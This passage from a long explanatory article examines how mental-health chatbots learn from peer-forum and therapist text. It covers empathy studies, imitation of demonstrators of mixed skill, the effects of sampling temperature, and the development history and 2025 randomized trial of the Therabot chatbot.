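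Eight trained workers used the scheme to label 10,143 replies from TalkLife and Reddit. Sharma and colleagues then trained a classifier on those labels and ran it on 235,000 mental-health exchanges on TalkLife, where the average reply scored 1.09 out of 6 for empathy. Among people who had joined in 2015, emotional reactions fell by 36% over three years, while interpretations and explorations barely changed. The trend held up when the researchers checked whether newcomers or people leaving the site could explain it. Peers on TalkLife evidently don't become more empathetic just by replying to more people.

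These figures include no comparison with therapists, so 1.09 is low on the scale but not necessarily low for a short written reply. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained therapists also tended to lose skill over time without deliberate practice and feedback. Peer replies also differed between sites. In the hand-labelled sample, 43% of replies on Reddit contained a strong interpretation, compared with 19% on TalkLife.

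Volunteers may benefit more from practice if they have had some training. 7 Cups is a site where people in distress chat with volunteer listeners, who must complete 30 to 60 minutes of training and pass an exam. In *Modeling Motivational Interviewing Strategies On An Online Peer-to-Peer Counseling Platform*, Shah, Holt and colleagues (2022) labelled 14,797 listener messages by counselling technique and used them to train classifiers to label the rest. They found that listeners asked more open questions as they gained experience, and that users were more satisfied with chats in which the listener affirmed them or reflected back what they had said.

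The likes in the TalkLife study are easier to interpret than public upvotes, because Sharma and colleagues counted likes from the person who had asked for help. Public upvotes also reflect the opinions of bystanders, who don't have to live with the advice. Replies with strong empathy got 45% more likes than replies with none. Replies with strong explorations, or probing questions, got 44% fewer likes than replies without any, but 47% more answers. Ranking replies by likes would therefore tend to push questions down the list, and a model trained on that ranking could learn to ask fewer of them.

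In *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024), two licensed clinical psychologists rated replies to 50 Reddit posts, each paired with either a real peer's reply or a short one from GPT-4. On EPITOME's scale of 0 to 2, the psychologists gave peers average scores of 0.23 and 0.50 for emotional reactions, and gave GPT-4 0.86 and 1.11. GPT-4 also scored higher on exploration. It was clearly better at encouraging positive change, scoring about 3.1 out of 5 compared with about 2.2 for peers. Peers and GPT-4 scored roughly the same on interpretations, with one psychologist rating peers higher.

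The study is small, and since no post had both kinds of reply, some of the difference may come from the posts rather than the replies. The two psychologists' empathy ratings also showed only fair to moderate agreement. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did no better on interpretations because it has no experiences of its own to relate to the person's. They observe that it often gives advice instead, which some clinicians may find condescending.

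They also found that the empathy of peers' replies varies with the poster's perceived race. GPT-4 guessed race from the posts, and a classifier scored the replies for empathy. The average score was 0.503 for posters perceived as white, 0.447 for those perceived as Black and 0.439 for those perceived as Asian. Perceived Asian posters also got the fewest replies. With one forum-style prompt, GPT-4's own replies to perceived Asian posters were 17% less empathetic than those to perceived white posters, a wider gap than the peers' 12%.

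### The case for lived experience

None of this would surprise defenders of peer support, because they value the relief of hearing from someone who has been through the same thing, practical knowledge that professionals don't have, and a variety of answers, rather than comforting phrases and neat advice. The research gives a good deal of support for these benefits.

*Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (Saha, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compared 138,758 peer replies from 55 Reddit communities with models' replies to the same 24,114 posts. GPT-4 Turbo's replies scored 19% higher on empathy and 62% higher on emotional support. But they used "I" and related words 70% less often and referred to the past 62% less often, since GPT-4 Turbo has no past to describe. Its replies also varied less in meaning, lying 57% closer to the average reply than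 the peers' did. Saha and colleagues link the greater variety in peer replies to unconventional suggestions drawn from the peers' own lives.

Peers' practical knowledge is easiest to see in a study of dementia care. *One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) took 85 questions from a forum for carers of people with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia. It compared the forum's replies with answers from four physicians, GPT-4, and a version of GPT-4 that first looked up similar discussions among carers. The physicians and both versions of GPT-4 gave organised, advice-centred answers. The peers covered more topics, including access to a parent's money, power of attorney, family conflict and daily routines. One carer recommended fitting door locks high up, saying nothing else had let them sleep.

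Peers did worse on most of the scores. An LLM judge gave them 0.69 out of 1 for useful information, against 0.93 for the physicians and a little over 0.92 for both versions of GPT-4. Ni and colleagues checked the judge against three graduate-level coders on a sample and found close agreement, but no clinician checked whether the advice was correct. Peers also scored about 0.44 for similarity to the physician's answer, against about 0.65 for the GPT-4 versions. A tip about door locks lowers that score if the physician didn't mention it, yet carers may go to a forum because they want something a doctor wouldn't write.

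Ni and colleagues also scored each peer comment separately and averaged the results. If one person offers comfort, another explains power of attorney and a third recommends a lock, each comment looks incomplete, although the carer can read all three. The Reddit posts in Saha and colleagues' study averaged almost six replies each. A fair test of peer support would compare the whole thread with the model's single answer, and none of these comparisons did.

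The case also rests on users' opinions. Shah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who used 7 Cups rated its volunteers about as helpful as psychotherapy and felt that they were more genuine than professional therapists. These ratings deserve weight because people who seek help can judge well whether they felt understood. They are weaker evidence that people got better, because users who found the volunteers useless had probably left, and no one assigned people at random to a volunteer or a therapist. Shah and colleagues also mention research in which some 7 Cups volunteers felt unprepared for the work.

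Clinical scales give some credit for lived experience. EPITOME gives its full two points to an interpretation that describes a similar experience, and the psychologists found peers and GPT-4 about equal on interpretations. Most of these scales don't measure the content of experience, such as which form to file first or how the second week feels. They also don't account for whether a disclosure is true, so a model that wrote "I also have anxiety attacks" would earn the same two points as a person who has them.

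Whether lived experience is still useful as training text depends on what makes it valuable. A model can in principle learn that high locks help and pass that on without pretending to have fitted one, but if the value lies in knowing that another person went through the same thing, copying the words won't transfer it. In Ni and colleagues' experiment with retrieved discussions, two annotators judged that 82% of the retrieved posts had visibly influenced the answers, yet on nearly every measure the answers were hard to tell from plain GPT-4's. They used information from the posts but still read like a consultation. Fine-tuning changes a model more deeply than retrieval does, so it might carry over more of the posters' manner, including claims of personal experience that would be false coming from a model.

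Recognition can also make bad advice more persuasive, as when someone writes "Same thing happened to me" and then advises "Push through". Only a clinician can judge the advice, although patients can judge whether the recognition helped.

### How far can a post stand for a session?

CounselBench compares chatbots' answers with therapists' written answers on CounselChat, not with therapy sessions. In a session, a therapist who isn't sure what a client means can ask. On CounselChat, the therapist has only a paragraph from a stranger and must either guess or write something general, which was the raters' most common complaint. But the format can't fully explain why the therapists did worse than the models, which had the same paragraph and word limit.

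The instructions may explain some of the difference between the models' answers and the therapists'. Li and colleagues told the models that there would be no second message, so the models wrote complete answers, while some of the therapists were presumably hoping their reply would lead to a phone call. Ni and colleagues gave physicians a task more like the models', asking them to imagine the carer in their office and to be both empathetic and accurate. These physicians scored as well as GPT-4 on useful information. The comparison is loose because they were doctors, not therapists, and both the questions and the judge were different. Still, it suggests that the quality of professionals' answers depends heavily on what they are asked to write.

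Rating answers one at a time also favours replies that settle the question. In session, a therapist may hold back advice for weeks while the client works something out. The 7 Cups listeners' most successful techniques, reflecting and affirming, work over several messages. A therapist who posted only a good open question on CounselChat would probably have scored badly.

People in these studies seem to distinguish a good written answer from good care. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, 76% of the public participants said they would rather get help from a human therapist, even though they had rated the models' answers higher. Only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend a model even for general information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice a client gets in psychotherapy. Some of this may be prejudice or professional self-interest,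 but people can prefer a model's written answers and a therapist's care without contradiction. The researchers warn that answers on a public forum may not meet professional standards, and that an answer people rate poorly could still have more therapeutic value.

Li and colleagues defend their format well by noting that many real services, such as forums and patient messaging systems, often involve one question and one reply. A careless sentence can do harm there. CounselBench is a sound test of posts, which are what developers train on. A support model that perfectly imitated CounselChat's short, popular answers would give answers that practitioners rate at about 2.6 out of 5, however good the therapists who wrote them are in their offices. No study here had the same therapists both write posts and treat clients, or followed up with the people who posted questions to see whether the replies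 helped.

A forum thread can resemble a counseling session more closely than its individual posts do. Saha and colleagues read a sample of 50 posts and found that peers often asked for clarification before advising, and that the original poster came back to answer or thank them. The models' replies contained no requests for clarification. Most of the exchange between peers and poster is lost when someone makes training data by pairing the question with its most popular reply.

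## What does a model learn from people of mixed skill?

A developer who doesn't want to throw away most of a thread can train on every reply in it. Suppose ten people answer the woman who stopped her antidepressant. Six write "push through" and four tell her to ring her prescriber. The model can't give both answers a probability of 100%, so it minimizes its loss by matching the proportions, 60% and 40%. If each answer is treated as a single unit, the average loss is then 0.67. A model that gave "push through" 90% would have an average loss of 0.98, because its loss on each of the four dissenting replies would be much higher.

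Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, write this down for any number of demonstrators $k$:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that demonstrator $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\bar f$ is the mixture that a perfect imitator would learn. The formula assumes unlimited data and demonstrators who are all equally likely to answer any question. On a real forum, a few prolific posters would have much more weight in the mixture than the rest.

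A model that samples from the unaltered mixture of its demonstrators' answers can't beat the best demonstrator on average. If every answer has a score, the model's expected score is the average of the demonstrators' expected scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. For example, if one pharmacist is right 90% of the time, nine peers are right 50% of the time, and all ten contribute equally, the model is right 54% of the time.

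### Cues to who is speaking

The mixture depends on $x$, which includes the prompt and the reply so far. A reply that opens with "Therapist here" tends to continue differently from one that opens with "Same thing happened to me". Using these cues improves next-word prediction, so training teaches the model to use them even if nobody labels the speakers.

Chess provides the clearest evidence because players have ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on the written moves of 16 million games, without the ratings. A simple classifier applied to the larger model's internal activity distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained model. Karvonen then shifted that activity in the direction that separated strong play from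 weak. On boards that began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate against an easy setting of the chess engine Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. Shifting the activity the other way cut the rate to 5.9%. The unaltered model may have won so rarely because the random openings resembled beginners' play and it continued in the same style.

A model that plays like a beginner can still know how to play well. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that takes a player's rating as an input and predicts that player's moves. The study used positions where the model blundered at low ratings and found the best move at high ones. Classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to a piece, from the model's internal activity with about 96% accuracy, and the accuracy barely changed with the rating. Retraining only the final layer raised the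 model's rate of finding the best move at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. By analogy, a support model that answers like a peer may still represent the answer a therapist would give.

Something similar seems to happen with true and false statements. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that reliable sources share features such as a formal style, and that models learn to represent this kind of speaker. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. On unrelated questions from the same test, its share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers cut that share to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain.

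The results were less hopeful on a second set of misconceptions, where human judges found 54% of the original model's answers truthful, 59% after training on true answers and 31% after training on false ones. Only the drop exceeded the margin of error. The first test may have made the method look better than it is, since "no" is often the right answer in it, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. Their results suggest that training on bad answers can make a model give bad answers more generally, an effect that later experiments with deliberately wrong advice have examined more closely.

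Developers can strengthen the cues by labelling the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of pretraining. Afterwards, the model scored 60.9% on a common-sense test when the prompt included the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it included that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. In a related experiment, invented addresses suited to each test made almost no difference to the scores of a model with ordinary pretraining. A forum dataset could carry labels such as "therapist" or "peer" in the same way, if the people who compiled it hadn't deleted that information.

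Without such labels, a developer can still write "You are an experienced therapist" in the prompt. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested similar prompts, though not for therapists. The personas improved tone and format, and a "safety monitor" persona raised refusals on one test of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. But on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, expert personas lowered accuracy from 71.6% to at most 68.0%. A therapist prompt may therefore be more reliable for making a model sound like a therapist than for giving it a therapist's knowledge.

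Users also give cues without meaning to. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports an experiment in which researchers added typos, slang or hesitant wording to patients' notes without changing the clinical facts. Four models became 7% to 9% more likely to suggest managing the problem at home, and colourful language had the largest effect. By contrast, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that human clinicians' treatment recommendations stayed mostly consistent across such changes. Neither source links the models' behaviour to forum text, but one would expect it if a misspelled, slangy message resembles a forum post and draws a forum-style answer. If so, the woman's late-night message would get worse advice than the same facts in a doctor's letter.

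### Low temperature and the majority's answer

Chatbots rarely sample from the mixture exactly as they learned it. Developers usually set a *temperature*, $T$, which changes how strongly the program favours probable words. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) gives the standard rule, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

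$$p_T(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/T}}$$

A sampling temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the model's answer probabilities unchanged. Below 1, in *low-temperature sampling*, the model gives its most probable answers more often than those probabilities imply. Near 0, it almost always gives the most probable answer.

If 70% of replies give the right advice and 30% give one particular piece of wrong advice, the rule at $T = 0.5$ squares both numbers, giving 0.49 and 0.09. The right advice then comes up 0.49/0.58, or about 84%, of the time. If instead 60% of replies repeat the same myth and 40% are right, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and the myth's share rises to 0.36/0.52, or about 69%.

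The right advice doesn't need a majority if the wrong answers differ from one another. The table shows how often the model would give the right advice in three cases.

| Replies in the training data | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, 30% the same wrong answer | 70% | 84% | over 99% |
| 40% right, 60% the same myth | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 40% right, 60% spread evenly over six wrong answers | 40% | 73% | over 99% |

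In the last two cases, equally many people are wrong. Lowering the temperature makes scattered errors fade and amplifies a shared one.

Zhang and colleagues call it *transcendence* when a model outperforms every demonstrator it learned from. They prove that, under their assumptions, sampling at a low temperature can produce transcendence only if always choosing the most probable answer, which is in effect a vote among the demonstrators, would beat the best demonstrator.

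The researchers tested the idea with games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. At a temperature of 1, they didn't beat the players they learned from. Lowering the temperature raised the share of positions in which the 1000 model found the best move from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions, probably ones where players blunder in different ways and the vote cancels the blunders.

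The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves, and suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. Similarly, some peers on a forum may advise on drug withdrawal like a clinician who makes random mistakes. But a peer who describes what the second week feels like is answering a different question, and averaging many such answers won't produce a clinical one.

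The vote is also more complicated for written advice, because temperature acts on one token at a time rather than on the whole reply. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that lowering the temperature is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of complete answers. Lowering the temperature can also give a catchphrase an advantage over careful advice that everyone phrases differently. Suppose 70% of replies are right but begin in seven different ways, each used in 10% of replies, while the other 30% repeat a myth and all begin "Push through". Setting $T = 0.5$ squares each opening's probability before rescaling. The squares for the seven right openings add up to 0.07, while the myth's square is 0.09, so the myth now comes up 56% of the time.

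Preference learning can make a model's answers less varied even before anyone sets a sampling temperature. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of answers and DPO reduced it. After DPO, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test, the answers to each question all meant much the same thing. According to research reviewed in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), one likely cause is that raters prefer typical answers to less typical ones that are equally correct. The paper adds that this narrowing isn't inevitable and that some models are more varied than the people they imitate. A myth that makes up 60% of the training replies could therefore make up much more than 60% of a finished chatbot's replies at $T = 1$.

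### Three ways to beat the demonstrators

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for a group to do better than its members, of which voting is only one. The researchers tested each by fine-tuning language models on statements about invented people and places. Simulated experts wrote the statements, so the researchers could control what each expert knew.

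**Denoising** works like a majority vote. It succeeds if people answer the same kinds of question and their errors are independent. In one simulation, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 experts, each right about 20% of the facts, got more than 80% right at low temperature, but did little better than the experts at a temperature of 1.

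**Selection** relies on people writing mostly about what they know. For two demonstrators $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x$ is how well a person answers question $x$, and $g$ is that person's share of the replies to it. In words, the better answerer must also tend to be the more frequent one.

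Suppose a pharmacist is right about 90% of medication questions and 50% of questions about getting through a bad night, and a peer has the opposite strengths. Each averages 70% across the two subjects. If each writes 80% of the replies on their stronger subject, a model that simply imitates their replies is right 82% of the time on both subjects, with no reduction in sampling temperature. If each writes half the replies on both subjects, the model is right 70% of the time.

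Forums may not meet this condition for medical questions. Professionals wrote 9% of the comments in the threads Lahnala and colleagues studied. If the pharmacist wrote the same share of the medication replies, the imitator would be right about 54% of the time on medication questions. For practical questions, such as how to talk to an employer about sick leave, people who have done it may well write most of the answers.

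In the experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each simulated expert knew just 10% or 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. Abreu and colleagues present this selection as the remedy when non-experts share misconceptions, which they say is often the case in reality. But their experts' false beliefs were still random substitutions, so the experiment didn't test specialists against a single widely shared misconception.

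**Generalization** means answering a question that no demonstrator could answer, by combining what several of them know. One forum member might know which family of drugs the woman's antidepressant belongs to, and another might know which families tend to cause withdrawal symptoms. This was much harder for the models. They answered 34% of these two-step questions correctly, while a crude shortcut based on which facts occur together got 20%. When the models could write out the intermediate step, accuracy passed 60%. The training data needed many examples of facts already combined, and a forum where most people tell their own story may offer few.

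### Weighting people by their skill

Instead of hoping for a good vote, a developer could try to work out who is competent and give those people more weight. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, do this without ratings or credentials. Their method needs to know only which demonstrator took which action. It assumes that each person acts as follows:

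$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

Here $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ is the probability that ideal behaviour assigns to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions. The expertise $\rho_i(s)$ runs from 0, where person $i$ picks actions at random, to 1, where they behave ideally. Training estimates the ideal behaviour and everyone's expertise together. It assigns higher expertise to people whose actions fit the current estimate of ideal behaviour, and then gives their actions more influence on that estimate. Expertise can vary with the situation, so someone can be rated skilled at one task and unskilled at another.

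Overall, the method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. The results varied a good deal by task:

- In a simulated grid with obstacles, one demonstrator in ten was competent. Plain imitation scored 0.18 and the new method 0.91, where 1 is the maximum. Plain imitation reached only 0.63 when all ten were competent, so poor demonstrators don't account for the whole difference.
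- In a task where a robot arm places a nut on a rod, Beliaev and colleagues used demonstrations by six people of varying skill. Success averaged 66.4% across different mixes of people, compared with 61.6% for the best competing imitation method. On the full dataset the two tied at 78%.
- In chess endgames, the method put five groups of players in the right order of skill without seeing their ratings.
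- In a series of three simulated tasks, each demonstrator was skilled at one and nearly random at the others. The method scored 0.70, against 0.44 for the best demonstrator. When everyone was good at everything, it did slightly worse than they did.

To use this on a forum, a developer would need to know which replies came from the same person. Neither Amod's copy of CounselChat nor Chandra and colleagues' merged replies show that. Each person must also have written enough to judge. PsyQA's prolific responders would qualify, but many forum users presumably post a few times and leave. Two people almost never write the same paragraph, whereas chess players can make the same move, so somebody would have to make the replies comparable by reducing them to claims such as "stop at once" or "come off gradually".

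The harder problem is that the formula treats mistakes as random. If six of the ten replies say "push through" and the other four say "ring your prescriber", either the six are experts and the four are guessing, or the reverse. The first explanation fits the data better because it leaves fewer people's answers to chance, so the method would rate the four who were right as unskilled. Their answers to other questions could correct this if the six are erratic elsewhere and the four are not. But the method would still accept a myth if the people who repeat it generally give sensible advice.

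Outside knowledge can break such a tie. *People on Drugs* (Mukherjee, Weikum and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2014) used 2.8 million posts by 15,000 users of a health forum to jointly estimate which users were trustworthy and which statements about side effects were true. Expert medical databases supplied labels for some statements, which helped the system assess the rest. It identified side effects with 82% accuracy. The study did not treat the forum's "thanks" votes as a sign that a statement was correct. The system classifies claims rather than writing answers, but a developer could use its classifications to decide which replies to train on.

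A much cruder option is to weight whole sources. *OpenChat* (2023) does this with conversations from two language models, giving full weight to GPT-4's and less to GPT-3.5's. The equivalent for a forum would be to give licensed therapists' posts full weight and peers' posts less. CounselBench's low ratings for therapists' posts make that look unwise as a general rule, and such a weighting would also discount peers on the subjects they know best. Weights based on estimated expertise in each subject could favour a carer's advice on door locks and a pharmacist's on doses.

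### Which forum errors are likely to be shared?

The experiments on beating or weighting demonstrators used chess, robots, simulated grids, synthetic facts and one reading-comprehension test, in which Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures helped. A program can check the answers in all of these. None of the studies measured how often people on a support forum make the same mistake, so what follows is reasoning rather than a finding.

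People who misremember a dose, a drug's name or the length of a waiting list probably make mostly different mistakes, so a model trained on advice from many of them should be more accurate on these details than most of them are.

*Folk remedies* are more likely to appear in many people's advice, because people pass them on. One person may recommend a herb and another a supplement, so no single remedy would clearly win a vote. But the replies can share an assumption, for example that natural products are safe to take alongside an antidepressant, and a model could learn that assumption from all of them.

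Reassurance is a more likely habit for a model to pick up from forum posts. "It gets better" and "push through" are kind, short and easy to repeat, which helps them spread. Adding more such replies doesn't correct the bias that arises when people who had a bad time leave the forum. Distress can spread in the same way. Therabot, a therapy chatbot, was first trained on forum posts, and its early replies sounded more like a distressed poster than a helper.

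People who offer *diagnosis at a distance* share the habit of diagnosing from a post, though their diagnoses may differ. Four people can read the same post and suggest bipolar disorder, ADHD, trauma and a thyroid problem. Sampling the model at a low temperature won't reliably produce any one of these, but all four replies teach it to name a condition after reading a paragraph. Professionals seem to do this to some extent too, since CounselBench raters complained about therapists' assumptions.

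Omissions are the hardest to repair. If hardly anyone in a thread asks the woman whether she is having suicidal thoughts, the question has almost no probability in the mixture, and lowering the temperature makes it even less likely. Weighting helps only if at least one demonstrator asked.

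## What happened when Therabot's training text was replaced?

If forum posts lack an important question, a developer can have someone write it. Researchers at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire took this approach with Therabot, a therapy chatbot they began building in 2019, after trying forum posts and then recordings of therapists. The clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson, who started the project with the psychiatrist Michael Heinz, described all three attempts in a 2025 interview with the podcast host John Moe. His account of the early versions is a recollection, not a published experiment.

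### Forum posts, then therapists on video

The team started with peer forums because the text was plentiful and earlier research had linked forums to better mental health, for example among cancer survivors. They trained a generative model of the time on posts about depression and peers' replies, then asked it what a depressed person should do. Jacobson recalls that it generated a reply about feeling depressed every day and having no energy to get out of bed, which included the line "I just want my life to be over."

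The chatbot failed as a helper but imitated a forum fairly faithfully, since peers often answer a disclosure with one of their own. The opening posts may also have contributed. Someone who begins a post with "I'm depressed" usually goes on to describe the depression, so if the team trained the model on whole threads, predicting the next word would most naturally have led it to continue that person's story rather than reply as a helper.

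The research on cancer survivors was reasonably encouraging, but its participants had access to a whole forum. People may benefit from a forum even if few of its replies would be good as a chatbot's only answer.

Training on a different forum would probably have produced different failures. In PsyQA's popular answers, writers seldom disclose anything about themselves, so a model trained on those answers would be more likely to interpret the user's problem at length than to express despair of its own.

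The team trained the second version on psychotherapy training videos. Thousands of these videos exist to teach trainee therapists how to act in a session. When asked the same question about depression, the new model replied "Mm-hm", and when pressed, "Go on." Within three to five turns, it typically told users that their problems came from their relationship with their mother, even though they had not mentioned her. The team judged about 1 in 10 replies to be both personalized and acceptable.

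The model had again copied its training text. Therapists on video often say very little, and "mm-hm" can follow almost anything a client says. Because "mm-hm" recurs in every session, while a useful reply has to fit a particular client, it can become more probable than any single helpful sentence.

A transcript leaves out the nod and attentive face that accompany the murmur on video. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years' experience who had no part in the project, told Valley News (2026) that an app responds only to the words a person types, while a therapist also reads behaviour and emotional reactions. A model trained on transcripts has the same limitation during training, because transcripts record what the therapist said but not everything the therapist was responding to.

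The remark about the mother probably has a similar origin. A real therapist might offer that interpretation after hours of hearing about the client's childhood. The model seems to have learned that therapists say such things, but not how much they need to hear first.

These videos featured therapists, so the team had already moved from peer to professional text by the second version, but professional text alone did not make a usable chatbot.

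### Writing answers for a chatbot to give

For the third version, the team wrote its own training data. Experts wrote dialogues in which a patient describes a problem and Therabot gives the best reply the writer can think of. A second expert reviewed each dialogue before it entered the training set. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) describes the dialogues as simulated sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on habits of thought and behaviour. The team included a board-certified psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist.

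Jacobson told Moe that the writers imagined themselves as Therabot and asked what they would want it to say. This differs from recording what they would say in their own offices. A psychologist may spend three to six hours on assessment before offering any treatment, but the team found that users would not accept a chatbot that kept asking questions and gave nothing back. Therabot therefore starts early on whatever problem the user brings, which it would not have learned to do from transcripts of even excellent therapy.

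Writing to order also let the team cover situations that existing text handles badly. In Hepburn's *The AI Chatbot Will See You Now*, Jacobson gives several examples:

- A user with social anxiety gets help planning small, gradually harder steps into the situations they avoid.
- A user who tells Therabot "I love you" gets an interested question about the feeling, not a declaration in return.
- A user in crisis gets crisis support in the conversation, because the team wrote training dialogues for such moments and chose not to have Therabot end the chat.

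Other dialogues cover overlapping problems, such as drinking to get through social occasions. Therabot is supposed to ask questions that lead users to examine their distorted beliefs, since telling users they are wrong tends to make them defensive.

In mid-2022, about six months before ChatGPT's launch, the team judged 9 in 10 of Therabot's replies to be personalized and evidence-based. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that more than 90% of replies in early evaluations were consistent with best therapeutic practice. Jacobson says this gave the team the confidence to run a clinical trial.

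By 2025, more than 100 people had spent over 100,000 hours on Therabot, the equivalent of one person working full time for about 50 years. Jacobson mentioned the figure to Moe while explaining where the dialogues came from, but Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025), a repost of a Medscape news report, attributes the hours to creating and refining the software, so some of them evidently went into things other than dialogue. The total also includes work done after mid-2022, so the jump to 9 in 10 must have taken fewer hours than that.

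### The 2025 trial

Heinz, Jacobson and their colleagues published a randomized trial of Therabot in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults online across the United States. All had symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these problems. Dartmouth describes the participants as diagnosed, but according to Psychiatric News they reported their own symptoms.

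The researchers gave 106 people the app immediately and put 104 on a waitlist. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four. The waitlist group got access after eight weeks and could seek other treatment in the meantime. Only seven people dropped out, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent appraisal of the paper.

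| Average fall in symptom score | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (scale of 0–27), 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| Depression, 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |
| Anxiety, 4 weeks | 2.32 | 0.13 | 2.19 |
| Anxiety, 8 weeks | 3.18 | 1.11 | 2.07 |
| Weight concerns (scale of 0–100), 4 weeks | 9.83 | 1.66 | 8.17 |
| Weight concerns, 8 weeks | 10.23 | 3.70 | 6.53 |

All six differences were statistically significant. Researchers often compare results across scales using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.8 is large. For anxiety, *d* was 0.84 at four weeks (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.79 at eight (0.32 to 1.26). For weight concerns, it was 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) and then 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18). The intervals include effects from modest to very large.

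News reports usually led with Dartmouth's figure of a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms among Therabot users after eight weeks. Dartmouth also reported average improvements of 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. But the waitlist group's depression scores also fell, by 4.22 points compared with 7.93 for Therabot users. If both groups started with similar scores, the waitlist group improved by about 27% without the chatbot.

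The Mental Elf notes that a drop of at least five points on the depression scale counts as clinically meaningful. The average Therabot user's score fell by more than that, but the gap between the groups was 3.5 points at four weeks and 3.7 at eight. The threshold is meant for one person's change, not a gap between groups. Still, the gap was smaller than the average user's improvement, so part of that improvement would probably have happened without Therabot.

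People used Therabot for an average of about six hours and 260 messages, though one participant sent a single message and another sent 1,557. They rated their working relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist. Jacobson told Moe that he was surprised by the strength of this bond but not by the size of the improvement.

Jacobson says the team monitored every message in near real time, and Jacobson read almost all of them in the first half of the trial. Separate models classified the level of risk in users' messages. Hepburn reports in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that when these models detected a possible crisis, a button for emergency services and crisis lines began to flash, and a member of the care team called or texted the user. The team had spent two of its five years of development on safety.

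Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply from Therabot, such as one giving medical advice. They reviewed replies after Therabot sent them, so a user could have read bad advice before they corrected it.

Staff corrected 13 of Therabot's replies. The 106 users sent roughly 27,500 messages, so if Therabot replied to each one, staff corrected about 1 reply in 2,100. If 1 reply in 10 had still fallen short, as in the earlier evaluation, about 2,750 replies would have been poor. Either Therabot had improved a great deal since 2022, or staff corrected only serious faults and let merely unhelpful replies pass. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the gap, since staff would not phone a participant to apologise for an unhelpful reply.

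### How much credit belongs to the training text?

Jacobson concludes from the three versions that the models imitated their training data, and that the first two had the wrong data. The way those two failed is good evidence of imitation. A merely weak model tends to wander or contradict itself, but these failed in ways that matched their sources, one sounding like a distressed forum user and the other like a caricature of a therapist.

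The jump from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10 is harder to attribute because language models improved quickly between 2019 and 2022. Jacobson told Hepburn that the team had worked with several models and changed them over time. A better model given the same videos might have said "mm-hm" less often.

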